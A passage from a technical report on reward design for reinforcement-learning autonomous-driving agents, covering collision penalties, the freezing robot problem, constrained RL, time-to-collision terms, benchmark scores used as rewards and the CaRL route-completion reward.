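A collision penalty low enough to keep a beginner moving is therefore far too low for an agent that drives well. Knox and colleagues conclude that the true reward should use the penalty people would want on real roads, whatever the agent's skill, so they suggest starting a beginner with a policy that can already drive, or raising the collision penalty as its skill improves. If the final penalty is 1,000, for example, the designer could start at 50 and reach the full value once the agent completes about nine trips in ten. The lower penalty is a temporary shaping reward and does not affect which policy is best once it is removed. Knox and colleagues propose this schedule but do not test it.

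Large penalties are also hard for a network to learn. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the same collision penalty as LeTS-Drive. A car that hits something at 6 metres per second loses 36,500 points, while a stationary car loses 4 per step. The expected return therefore changes abruptly wherever a crash becomes possible. The researchers made it smoother by learning separate estimates for collision penalties and everything else, then combining them. This keeps the penalty at full size and removes one practical reason to reduce it.

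### What happens when the weights change

Few experiments vary only the collision penalty. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports one in which a simulated robot has to get past pillars. A collision didn't end the episode and lost only 0.2 points per step, so the robot could cut through a pillar for little penalty. The researchers raised the penalty to 5 and to 10, and trained ten policies at each value from different random seeds.

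At a penalty of 10, the collision rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. The policies still reached the goal safely in 55.6% of runs when the pillars' radius was 4 centimetres instead of the 3 used in training, so they had not generally learned to stand still. But the benefit varied a lot between seeds. Only three of the ten policies kept more than 20 millimetres from the pillars, while all 30 policies trained with an extra term that repelled the robot from obstacles did. The researchers tried only two larger penalties and don't rule out that an even larger one would work better.

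*Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studied the same trade-off in driving by varying the penalty on jerk rather than the collision penalty. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as jolting. Only the ratios between the weights matter in a weighted sum, so raising the weight on jerk makes the collision penalty relatively smaller. The researchers tested the policy for each weight on about 19,000 simulated merges.

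| Task | Trained policies | Weight varied | Collisions | Other effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot passing pillars | 10 per new penalty | Collision penalty, from 0.2 to 10 | Fell from 6.5% to 1.0% | Average clearance of 17.3 mm at a penalty of 10 |
| Merging onto a motorway | 1 per weight | Jerk weight, from 0 to 0.00075 | None at either weight | Average jerk fell from 5.68 to 1.52 m/s³ |
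| Merging onto a motorway | 1 per weight | Jerk weight above 0.00075 | Rose with the weight | Jerk tended to keep falling |

Up to a weight of 0.00075, the ride became smoother without any observed crashes. At higher weights, the agents drove more comfortably but less safely. Even the crash-free result is weak by the standards of real traffic, because a policy that crashes on one merge in 6,300 would still have about a 5% chance of completing 19,000 merges without a crash. The policies also stopped on a few occasions at various weights, so the stops can't be attributed simply to the weight being too high or too low.

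Over-caution can also come from the term that rewards movement. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) describe two failures in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. A large reward for speed produced an agent that kept accelerating and soon crashed. Rewarding the agent for every second at any positive speed produced one that avoided collisions but drove too cautiously, presumably because crawling earned as much as keeping up with traffic. They fixed this by giving 0.5 points for accelerating or holding top speed and nothing for driving slowly. A collision subtracts 1 point, so two of these rewards offset it.

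This account of tuning doesn't include a table of weights and crash rates, but it agrees with a warning in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) that too small a weight on the desired speed produces a car that crawls or never moves. A designer whose agent stays still can therefore try increasing that weight before reducing the collision penalty.

### The freezing robot problem

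A robot may also stop because it predicts people's movements badly. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. It arises in planners, programs that predict how everyone nearby will move and then choose a path. In a complex enough crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

The planner's growing uncertainty about pedestrians' positions is part of the explanation. If a planner knows a pedestrian's speed only to within half a metre per second, then after four seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere along a four-metre stretch. With a dozen pedestrians, these stretches can cover the whole floor.

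Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it predicts exactly where everyone would walk in its absence. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, although they would step aside for somebody coming the other way. A car that needs a 20-metre gap to merge has the same difficulty when the cars on the motorway are 15 metres apart. If it assumes that nobody will slow down to let it in, it has to wait until the traffic thins.

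Trautman's remedy predicts the movements of the robot and the crowd together. The planner generates possible paths for the robot and each person, and combines them into joint futures. It gives little weight to any future in which two of them come too close, leaving mostly futures in which they make room for each other. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable future, and the planner repeats the calculation with new observations.

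Trautman first tested this on video filmed from above a doorway at ETH Zurich. In each of ten runs, two planners received the start and destination of a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. One planner expected cooperation and the other didn't. These averages come from the ten individual results. Distances are in pixels, and 13 pixels is roughly the width of a person's shoulders.

| | Path length | Closest approach to anyone | Runs with an approach under 13 pixels |
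| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real pedestrian | 378 | 20.9 | 3 |
| Planner that expects cooperation | 370 | 22.6 | 1 |
| Planner that doesn't | 403 | 28.3 | 2 |

The planner that didn't expect cooperation mostly took detours around the crowd. It had the largest average clearance, but two runs far from everyone account for much of that. It also had the closest approach of all, at 8 pixels. The test favours the cooperative planner, because the people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian the planner replaced, and they couldn't react to the robot.

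Trautman ran a real robot through a university dining hall at lunchtime, collecting 488 runs. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. The planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, which suggests that expecting too little of other people can itself be dangerous. In one run, a robot that hadn't anticipated cooperation hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

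### Finding out why a car won't move

None of these robots learned from a collision penalty, so a smaller penalty would not have corrected their predictions. It might still have made them move, so lowering the penalty until a stationary car starts driving is a poor test of what was wrong.

Suppose a car gains 10 more points by crossing a junction now than by waiting, and loses 1,000 points if it crashes. Crossing then scores better on average only if the chance of a crash is below about 1%. If the planner estimates a 5% chance, the car waits. The designer can check that estimate by having the car cross thousands of times in a simulator whose drivers react like real ones.

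If one crossing in 10,000 ends in a crash, the predicted risk was too high, and the car would have crossed under the same penalty with a correct estimate. If one in 20 does, the prediction was correct, and a lower penalty would only make the car accept that risk. The penalty itself may be too high if the planner correctly estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 and still waits. With a penalty of a million points, for example, it would cross only if the risk were below 1 in 100,000. Whether that is too strict depends on the risk that people would accept for the time saved, as in the calculation of indifference points.

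An empty road is a simpler test because a car that stays parked there can't be misjudging other drivers. Comparing its return with that of a competent drive, as in the earlier test, then shows whether the reward or the training is at fault.

Many trained policies have no separate component for predicting what other drivers will do. They learn how drivers respond from the simulator's traffic, and cars that replay recorded movements never make room for the agent. An agent trained among them could learn to freeze even if its reward has no fault. Retraining it with the same reward among cars that react would test this. But if the simulated drivers yield too readily, the agent learns to be not cautious enough, as happened with the Waymax agents, which crashed more often in replayed traffic.

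### Ending the episode without a penalty

Some designers try to avoid over-caution by leaving out the crash penalty. When the racing agent trained by Sivashangaran and colleagues crashes, it loses no points, but the episode ends and it misses any reward it would have earned afterwards. They left out the penalty so that the car would not keep needlessly far from the track's edges and the other cars.

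At full throttle, the agent earns 5 points per step. With its discount factor of 0.99, driving this way forever is worth 500 points, so a crash can lose that much. At half throttle, the agent earns 1.25 points per step and can lose 125. A stuck car earns nothing, so it loses nothing by crashing. A parked car also earns nothing, so any drive that earns points before crashing scores higher than staying parked. Scoring a crash above staying parked may not matter for a racing agent, but it would be a serious fault in a reward for ordinary driving.

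Sivashangaran and colleagues tested their agents on model cars, with another car approaching a junction from the right, head-on or from the left. In ten trials for each direction, their better policy avoided the other car eight times from the right, six times head-on and seven times from the left, compared with seven, one and six for a conventional planner. They didn't compare this policy with an agent trained with a crash penalty, so the trials don't show that a penalty would have made the car too cautious.

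In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also removed the explicit collision penalty in one of their CARLA experiments. Their agent still had a low collision rate and hit vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, less often than any other method they compared. But its reward also included judgements of danger from models trained on images and text, so the agent still lost reward for dangerous driving before a crash, rather than when it crashed.

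### Penalising needless stops

Another approach keeps the crash penalty but also penalizes standing still. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) subtracts a constant from the reward at every step, because a simulated vessel would otherwise earn zero by staying in a safe place. The constant is set so that a vessel following a clear path at a tenth of its top speed nets zero reward. Like any time penalty, it would also penalize a car waiting for a pedestrian.

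Penalizing only needless stops avoids this, but the designer has to define "needless" and choose the size of the penalty. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the penalty for unnecessary idling at 3.5 and the base penalty for a collision at 5. If the idling penalty applies at every step, two steps of idling add up to a penalty of 7, which exceeds the base collision penalty, although further terms increase the total penalty for a collision.

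Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, give a stop without a reason the same penalty as running a red light or failing to yield at a pedestrian crossing. A correct stop earns a moderate reward. Leaving out the separate collision penalty, suppose the agent thinks that a stop is required with probability p. Let u be the penalty and r the reward for a correct stop:

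- Expected reward for stopping: p × r − (1 − p) × u
- Expected reward for driving on: −p × u

Stopping scores better only if p, the probability that the car has to stop, exceeds u / (2u + r), where u is the penalty for a wrong stop and r is the reward for a correct one. This threshold is one half if r is zero and one third if r equals u. An agent that estimates a 30% chance that it has to stop would therefore score better by driving on, unless the collision penalty is large enough to change the result. In the simulation, the agent receives the colour of the light and the distance to anyone detected on the crossing, so it is seldom unsure whether it has to stop, but a real car would be unsure more often.

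Braoui and colleagues first penalised the agent for failing to brake within a fixed distance of a red light or crossing. The agent stopped too early when this distance was long, but when it was shorter, the agent escaped the penalty and learned to break the rules. They corrected both problems by changing what the agent observes. Whenever it has to stop, they place an imaginary car of zero length at the stop line, so the agent approaches the line as it would a stationary car ahead.

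### Setting a limit on collisions

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the collision weight with a limit on how often the agent may crash. The objective is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return without the collision term, J_C is the expected number of collisions per drive, and d is the limit. The most common method turns this into a weighted sum:

L = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

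The multiplier λ acts as the collision penalty, and the algorithm adjusts it during training:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (J_C − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty grows when the agent crashes more often than the limit allows and shrinks when it crashes less often, though never below zero.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a constraint on cost differs from an ordinary reward. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the limit on cost is 8. Only the second policy is allowed, but an agent that ignores cost would choose the first. A fixed penalty of more than 20/7 (about 2.9) points per unit of cost would also select the second. The designer would have to know that number in advance, whereas the constrained method searches for it.

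In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied the method to lane keeping in Duckietown, a miniature town for small robot cars. Their agent earns reward for distance, with limits on its average deviation from the lane centre and on its collisions, which are capped at 0.02 per episode. (They print a minus sign in the update rule, which would lower the penalty when the agent crashes too often. Their objective implies the plus sign used above.) They compared this agent with agents trained on a fixed reward, using two seeds and 100 test episodes for each method. Both agents in each pair in the table chose steering and speed commands the same way, either from a fixed list or from a continuous range.

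| Agent | Collisions per episode | Lane deviation (limit 0.5) | Distance reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reward, listed commands | 0.38 | 0.99 | 46.6 |
| Constrained, listed commands | 0.17 | 0.66 | 69.0 |
| Fixed reward, continuous commands | 0.34 | 1.04 | 51.3 |
| Constrained, continuous commands | 0.05 | 0.31 | 62.4 |

The constrained agents crashed less and drove farther, so their lower crash rate did not come from standing still. But neither met the collision limit, as one crashed more than eight times as often as it allowed and the other two and a half times as often. The gain in distance for continuous commands is also uncertain, because there were only two seeds and a spread of 22 points around the 62.4. The comparison is with one fixed reward, so better-chosen fixed weights might have done as well.

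Knox and colleagues suggest raising the collision penalty as the agent improves, but the multiplier's update rule raises it fastest when the agent crashes most. An agent early in training could therefore still learn to stay parked. Starting the multiplier at zero and adjusting it slowly gives the agent some time to learn, but the agent may exceed the crash limit many times during that period.

The designer still has to choose the limit. When Gao and colleagues relaxed the limit on lane deviation from 0.5 to 0.75, the agent strayed farther from the lane centre and covered more distance. Even with a limit of zero collisions, the designer has to choose a collision weight. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limit on collisions between agents is zero, so the multiplier can never fall. The researchers cap it, and the cap acts as the collision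 weight. Varying it changes the trade-off between safety and how well the agents cover their targets.

A car can also meet a limit on average collisions while crashing often in one place. If one trip in ten passes a certain junction, a fifth of those trips end in a crash there, and the car never crashes anywhere else, the average is 0.02 collisions per trip. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection to methods with a single multiplier. Some alternatives use a different multiplier for each state, and others correct each unsafe action before the car carries it out. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives formulas for both, each with a threshold that the designer has to set.

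A limit strict enough for real roads brings back the problem of rare crashes. For trips of one kilometre, even the hypothetical drunk teenager's rate of one collision in about 2,000 km corresponds to a limit of 0.0005 crashes per trip. Suppose the algorithm updates the penalty multiplier after every 100 drives, and the policy crashes twice as often as the limit allows. About 90% of the batches contain no crash, and after each of these the penalty shrinks slightly, even though the policy exceeds the limit. After a batch with one crash, the penalty grows by 19 times that amount, so it still rises on average.

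## Time-to-collision and other near-miss measures as reward terms

Crashes are rare, so a collision penalty rarely distinguishes careful driving from risky driving that happens to avoid a crash. Near misses are much more common, so many designers add a reward term for them that gives the agent feedback at every step. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining such a term with a collision penalty. Traffic engineers call the measures used in these terms surrogate safety measures because they stand in for crash risk.

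### Five measures of a near miss

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 15. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until they collide if neither changes speed, and it is finite only while the ego vehicle is faster. Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the leading car's current position. Required deceleration is the constant braking that just avoids contact if the leading car holds its speed.

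Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. It is most useful where paths cross, as when a cyclist leaves the crossing point 1.2 seconds before a car reaches it. A reward can include the measured value only after the second road user has arrived.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defines a safe following distance. It assumes that the leading car brakes as hard as it can, while the ego vehicle reacts late and brakes more gently:

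d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the leading car, and ρ is the ego vehicle's response time. During that time the ego vehicle accelerates at a rate of at most a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The leading car brakes at a rate of at most B. The table assumes ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Measure | Formula | 20 m gap, 20 m/s behind 15 m/s | 2 m gap, both at 20 m/s |
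| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-to-collision | gap / closing speed | 4 s | infinite |
| Time headway | gap / ego speed | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Post-encroachment time | ego arrival time − other's departure time | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Required deceleration | closing speed² / (2 × gap) | 0.63 m/s² | 0 |
| RSS safe distance | d, as above | 67 m | 57 m |

With a 20-metre gap, the TTC and the required deceleration suggest an easy situation, but the RSS safe distance is 67 metres, more than three times the gap. Much of that difference comes from the assumed values. Raising the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² reduces the safe distance to 47 metres. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning approach to driving that used RSS.

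### Loopholes in a time-to-collision penalty

A typical TTC term is zero above a threshold and negative below it. Braoui and colleagues use a logarithmic penalty with a threshold of two seconds. A penalty of ln(TTC/2), for example, is 0 at two seconds, −0.7 at one second and −3.0 at a tenth of a second. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) limits the TTC penalty to 1 point per step and deducts 50 points for a collision. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) adopts this kind of reward for simulated traffic of automated and human-driven cars.

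A larger margin above the threshold earns no extra reward, and the threshold itself can be far too low at high speed. At a TTC of two seconds, a car approaching a stationary queue at 10 metres per second has to brake at 2.5 m/s². At 30 metres per second it has to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road and more than most wet roads allow. An agent that is also rewarded for speed has an incentive to brake that late.

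A comfort score has shown the same kind of flat region. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner called Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. The planner's average peak jerk along the road rose by 0.14 m/s³ in replayed traffic and 0.21 m/s³ in reactive traffic, but its pass-or-fail comfort score hardly changed.

The last column of the measures table shows a more dangerous loophole. An ego vehicle 2 metres behind another car at the same speed has an infinite TTC and receives no penalty. If the leading car brakes at 8 m/s², the TTC drops below two seconds after 0.12 seconds, and the cars collide after 0.71 seconds if the ego vehicle hasn't braked. A simulated agent that reacts within a tenth of a second and brakes equally hard would stop just as the bumpers touch. In a simulator with no reaction delay, or one whose traffic never brakes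 hard, tailgating may never cause a crash from which the agent could learn to keep its distance.

Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC to headway because a short headway isn't always dangerous, while a short TTC requires an immediate response. TTC is therefore useful for detecting imminent danger but a poor measure of how much room the car needs, which a second term can address. *How to Brake?* (2025) combines a TTC penalty with a distance term, and Braoui and colleagues add a headway reward that peaks near the value typical of human drivers in recorded traffic.

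Other drivers can also trigger the penalty. If one cuts in 8 metres ahead of the ego vehicle while travelling 5 metres per second slower, the TTC drops to 1.6 seconds. Even if the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 3 m/s², the TTC stays below two seconds for nine steps of 0.1 seconds, and the logarithmic penalty adds up to about 1.5 points. This penalty would only add noise if the agent's actions had no effect on it, but the agent can make cut-ins less likely by leaving no room for them, and the TTC term doesn't penalise a tiny gap once the speeds match. The tailgating and cut-in loopholes are predictions from the formulas, not reported behaviour of trained agents.

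Driving slowly also avoids the penalty. At 15 metres per second in traffic moving at 20, the ego vehicle takes 67 seconds to cover a kilometre instead of 50. Under the invented reward from the start of this report, the extra time loses 5 points. Cars that cut in pull away from the slower ego vehicle, so they cause no TTC penalty. If driving at the speed of traffic would bring four cut-ins like the one above, with penalties totalling about 6 points, the slow drive scores higher.

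One way to discourage this is to multiply progress by a safety factor, so that the agent earns nothing for a wide gap alone. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) does this with factors for TTC, speed and other qualities. The TTC factor never falls below 0.1, so the agent would still earn more by making progress at a dangerously short TTC than by standing still. The reward therefore also subtracts a penalty when the TTC is nearly critical.

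### A near-miss term as safe shaping

Whether a near-miss term is shaping depends on why the designer wants it. A penalty for near misses belongs in the true reward if the designer cares about the near misses themselves, for example because they frighten passengers. If they matter only as a sign of crash risk, the penalty is shaping, and the designer could write it in potential-based form, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

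A potential can be based on TTC because TTC depends only on the current positions and speeds. Let Φ be ln(TTC/2) below two seconds and zero above. Without discounting, the agent loses 0.22 points when the other driver cuts in and regains them all once TTC is back above two seconds. The ordinary penalty would have subtracted 1.5 points. The agent also no longer gains anything by driving slowly to avoid the term.

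The logarithm has no lower limit, so this version needs one. If the limit is −3, a car about to crash has a potential of −3. The potential must be zero when the episode ends, so the car gets 3 points back on impact. The true reward therefore needs its own collision penalty, large enough to make crashing a bad choice. The shaping doesn't prevent tailgating, but makes it no more attractive than it was under the true reward.

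A potential based on crash risk would be more informative than one based on TTC alone. If the collision penalty is 1,000 and the ego vehicle has a 2% chance of crashing from its current state, a natural potential is −20. A car 2 metres behind another could then have a low potential even at equal speed. The designer would have to estimate the crash probabilities.

The near-miss terms described above don't have this form. *How to Brake?* calls its additional terms shaping, but it computes them from the current gap and closing speed, not from the change in a potential between steps.

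### Training with near-miss terms

It is hard to find experiments that train the same driver with and without a near-miss term and report crashes, speed and headway together. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) tests the removal of a TTC term, but its agents control traffic meant to endanger the ego vehicle. Without the term, the measure of how often TTC fell below three seconds dropped from 10.04% to 7.06%. The collision measure fell from 0.71 to 0.51, with spreads of 0.27 and 0.23, so that difference could be chance. The term clearly affected TTC, but the experiment can't show whether a similar penalty makes a careful driver crash less.

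A planner's TTC score can even improve while it crashes more often. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) took a planner that imitated human driving and trained it further with a reward similar to nuPlan's score. A collision or leaving the drivable area reduces this reward to zero, while terms such as comfort, speed-limit compliance and progress are added in a weighted sum. Training with a standard algorithm raised the TTC score from 90.0 to 91.6 but lowered the collision score from 94.8 to 93.9, meaning more collisions.

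Tang and colleagues blame the algorithm, which samples several drives from the same scene, subtracts their average reward from each drive's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose four drives in one scene earn 0, 1, 1 and 1 because one crashes, and four drives in another earn 0.98, 1, 1 and 1 because one is slightly uncomfortable. After the division, both scenes give the algorithm the same numbers. If it divides by a fixed constant instead, the crash counts 50 times as much as the discomfort. With that change and the same reward, the collision score rose to 97.3 and the TTC score to 95.0.

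### When the benchmark score is the reward

TTC and progress each make up 5/16 of the weighted average in nuPlan's closed-loop score. Failing the TTC test therefore lowers the score by 31 points out of 100, before any multiplying penalties apply, while losing 40% of the progress lowers it by only 12.5. Jaeger and colleagues halved their agent's reward during TTC violations when they trained it for nuPlan, so TTC was part of both the training reward and the benchmark score.

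NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings, uses a related formula, the PDM score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC and DAC are factors that penalize at-fault collisions and leaving the drivable area, EP measures progress, and C measures comfort. A plan that makes full progress but fails the TTC test scores 7/12 (0.58), while one that makes only 20% of the progress but passes the test scores 8/12 (0.67). A slow plan can therefore score higher than a faster one with a single near miss.

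*S2Planner* (2026) explains that the planner submits a single plan for the next four seconds and cannot revise it. A simulated controller follows the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the score as a training reward as well as for evaluation, and *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to predict the score and uses the predictions as the reward.

Zhu and colleagues checked what else changes when planners optimise such a score. Training the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner with PDMS as its reward raised its PDMS from 0.863 to 0.905. However, its lane-keeping score, which is not part of PDMS, fell from 0.860 to 0.802, and its planned heading became more than three times as jittery. Another planner, NoRD, improved on almost all of these measures, though it started from a much lower score. NoRD's plans also became slower and shorter. Its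 progress score still rose because a plan gets credit for progress only if it passes the collision and road tests, and more plans passed both.

PDMS also gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of plans, each with one plan on the correct side of the road and one on the wrong side. The wrong-way plans went an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but their scores differed from the correct plans' by only 0.00002. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the newer version of the score includes direction, traffic lights and lane keeping.

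Zhu and colleagues then tested five planners in 288 difficult scenes, with each planner replanning every half second. They compared each planner before and after optimisation, once with a controller following the plans and once with the car moving exactly as planned. Four of the planners were trained with reinforcement learning, while the fifth, TOAD, searches for a high-scoring plan as it drives.

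| Planner | PDMS with a controller | PDMS moving exactly as planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

For three of the five planners, the improvement became a large loss when the car moved exactly as planned. In Qwen-Drive's plans the car usually slowed down, but each new plan set a higher speed than the last, and the car left the road in 111 scenes instead of 26. This may be because the controller smooths out faults in the plans, so training on its output never corrects them. The experiment doesn't show which faults matter. Real cars have controllers too, so the losses suggest problems with the plans but don't predict how these planners would perform on a road.

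A follow-up, *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), trained a planner on an extended PDM score using recordings from downtown streets. The score for single plans rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but the collision rate also rose, from 7.8% to 12.2%, in 90 simulated events of four seconds each, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed there. After training, the planner's first step was on average 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. This hardly affected the score, because making only the first part of a plan 1 metre per second faster changed it by less than 0.001. But the car carries out only the first half second of each plan before it plans again. If every new plan added the full 0.70, the car would be almost 5 metres per second faster after seven plans.

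Zhu and colleagues then applied the same score to the drive that results from repeated planning. Collisions fell to 2.6%, and the share of successful events rose from 78.1% to 94.4%. The near-miss and progress terms were unchanged, so the larger fault was in applying them to single plans. But when they repeated the original training on NAVSIM, collisions fell from 4.4% to 3.1%, so optimising single plans doesn't always make driving worse.

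*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also reports fewer collisions, more completed scenes and better TTC in the company's own tests after training in a simulation that responds to the car's actions. *LaWanle* (2026) cites less favourable results from a benchmark with 28 kinds of events, in which the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Higher scores for single plans did not reliably lead to better results on that benchmark.

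TTC scores also weakly predict how well different planners drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the NAVSIM scores of eight planners with their driving scores on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with reactive traffic. The rank correlation was 0.59 for TTC and 0.83 for progress. The TTC scores all lay between 92.9 and 97.2, so they barely distinguish the planners.

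SafeDrive, the planner with the best TTC score, came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, which would make it an observed case of trading speed for safety. But the driving scores they compare come from a version of the benchmark that reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score of the eight planners.

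## Simple and many-term rewards compared in large-scale training

Reward terms for near misses, comfort or lane position give an agent more frequent feedback, but each one also gives it another way to collect reward without making progress. Jaeger and colleagues removed most of these terms. Their agent, CaRL, earns reward only for completing more of its route, and all other conditions either reduce that reward or end the drive.

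### A reward with one source

At each step the agent earns the percentage of the route it has just completed, multiplied by penalty factors, minus a terminal penalty T. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues use these factors:

- Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane: 0.
- Distance from the lane centre: from 1 at the centre down to 0 at the lane marking, except inside junctions.
- Speeding: from 1 at the limit down to 0 at 8 km/h above it.
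- Short time-to-collision: 0.5.
- Discomfort: 1 minus a twelfth for each of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning that the car exceeds.

A drive ends early if the car hits something, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or hardly moves for 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second on a one-kilometre route, with ten steps per second. Each step covers 0.1% of the route and earns 0.1 points. If the car is 2 km/h over the limit and has just come too close to another vehicle, the step earns 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375 points.

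A factor has no effect while the car is stationary, because there is no reward to reduce. The factors for time-to-collision and discomfort therefore last for 500 steps, so one near miss halves the reward for the next 50 seconds.

The reward has a simple structure, but its list of conditions is about as long as those in many weighted sums. It includes a lane-centre term, which Knox and colleagues would mostly count as shaping. Without that term, the agent still learned to drive but ignored the lanes and used the whole road surface.

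The reward also fails the first test from the survey of published rewards. With no soft penalties and no discounting, a completed trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns 49, and staying parked earns 0. Any policy that covers more than 1% of the route before crashing scores higher than one that stays parked. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small on purpose, so that a policy early in training doesn't lose reward by starting to drive.

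Discounting increases the risk worth taking under the reward. With their discount factor of 0.99, all the example car's future driving is worth about 10 points, so an immediate crash loses about 11. Waiting one second loses 0.96. So the agent gains by going now unless doing so adds more than about a 1 in 12 chance of an immediate crash. Under Isele's reward, without discounting, the threshold was 1 in 220.

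### The mini-batch experiment

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with the one from Roach, which adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. Roach's speed term had led some agents to wait at green lights. They trained agents on each reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that records driving with the current policy and then adjusts the network in small steps. It computes each adjustment from a sample of recorded time steps called a mini-batch.

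They tested the agents on 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged dangers. For each setting, the table gives the average driving score of five training runs, each tested three times, and the standard deviation between runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roach, many terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

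At the usual mini-batch size, the many-term reward did 13 points better than the simple reward, consistent with earlier reports that simple rewards give too little guidance in traffic. At the larger size, its performance collapsed. The agents stayed still on many routes, which earned them good position and orientation rewards but a poor speed reward. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

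Jaeger and colleagues call this a local minimum, which is the same thing as a local optimum in this report. A large mini-batch averages out more of the noise in each adjustment, and they suggest that this noise sometimes pushes an agent out of poor behavior it would otherwise keep.

They offer this only as a hypothesis. An agent that has just started to accelerate may be stuck, or it may only need more training. They enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of adjustments. If total training stayed at ten million steps, as their settings suggest, the number of adjustments fell from about 156,000 to 39,000. A longer run with the Roach reward would help to tell which explanation is right.

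Driving scores also depend on training settings unrelated to the reward. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach with its original settings but a learning rate 25 times higher, the driving score fell from 22 to 2. Replacing the whole group of settings while keeping the same reward raised it to 34.

The collapse is far too large to be chance, but with five runs each and that much spread, the final lead of 38 over 34 could easily be chance. The experiment shows that the better reward depends on the training set-up, as Booth and colleagues also found on their small grid. It doesn't show that many-term rewards generally fail at large mini-batch sizes.

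### Thirty times more data

Large mini-batches let many simulators collect data at once. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps (about a year of driving) and the mini-batch size from 1,024 to 16,384. The driving score, averaged over three runs, rose from 31 to 64. Training took a week on one machine with eight GPUs.

For comparison, the CaRL paper's reproduction of Roach with its original settings scored 22, and a planner that imitated the rule-based driver PDM-Lite scored 62. PDM-Lite itself scored 73, but it reads from the benchmark which staged danger is coming, an advantage no real car would have. CaRL drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite on average.

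The gap between 64 and 22 is weak evidence of the reward's effect alone, because the final agent also had 30 times as much training, a wider view of the road and a modified network. Jaeger and colleagues report no run of 300 million steps with the Roach reward.

### The survival bonus in nuPlan

The simple reward needed an addition in nuPlan, where a scene always lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route after ten. After completing the route, the agent could earn no more reward and could lose very little. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions.

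They therefore gave 60% of the total reward for getting through the scene and 40% for the route:

R* = 0.4 × R + 60/N

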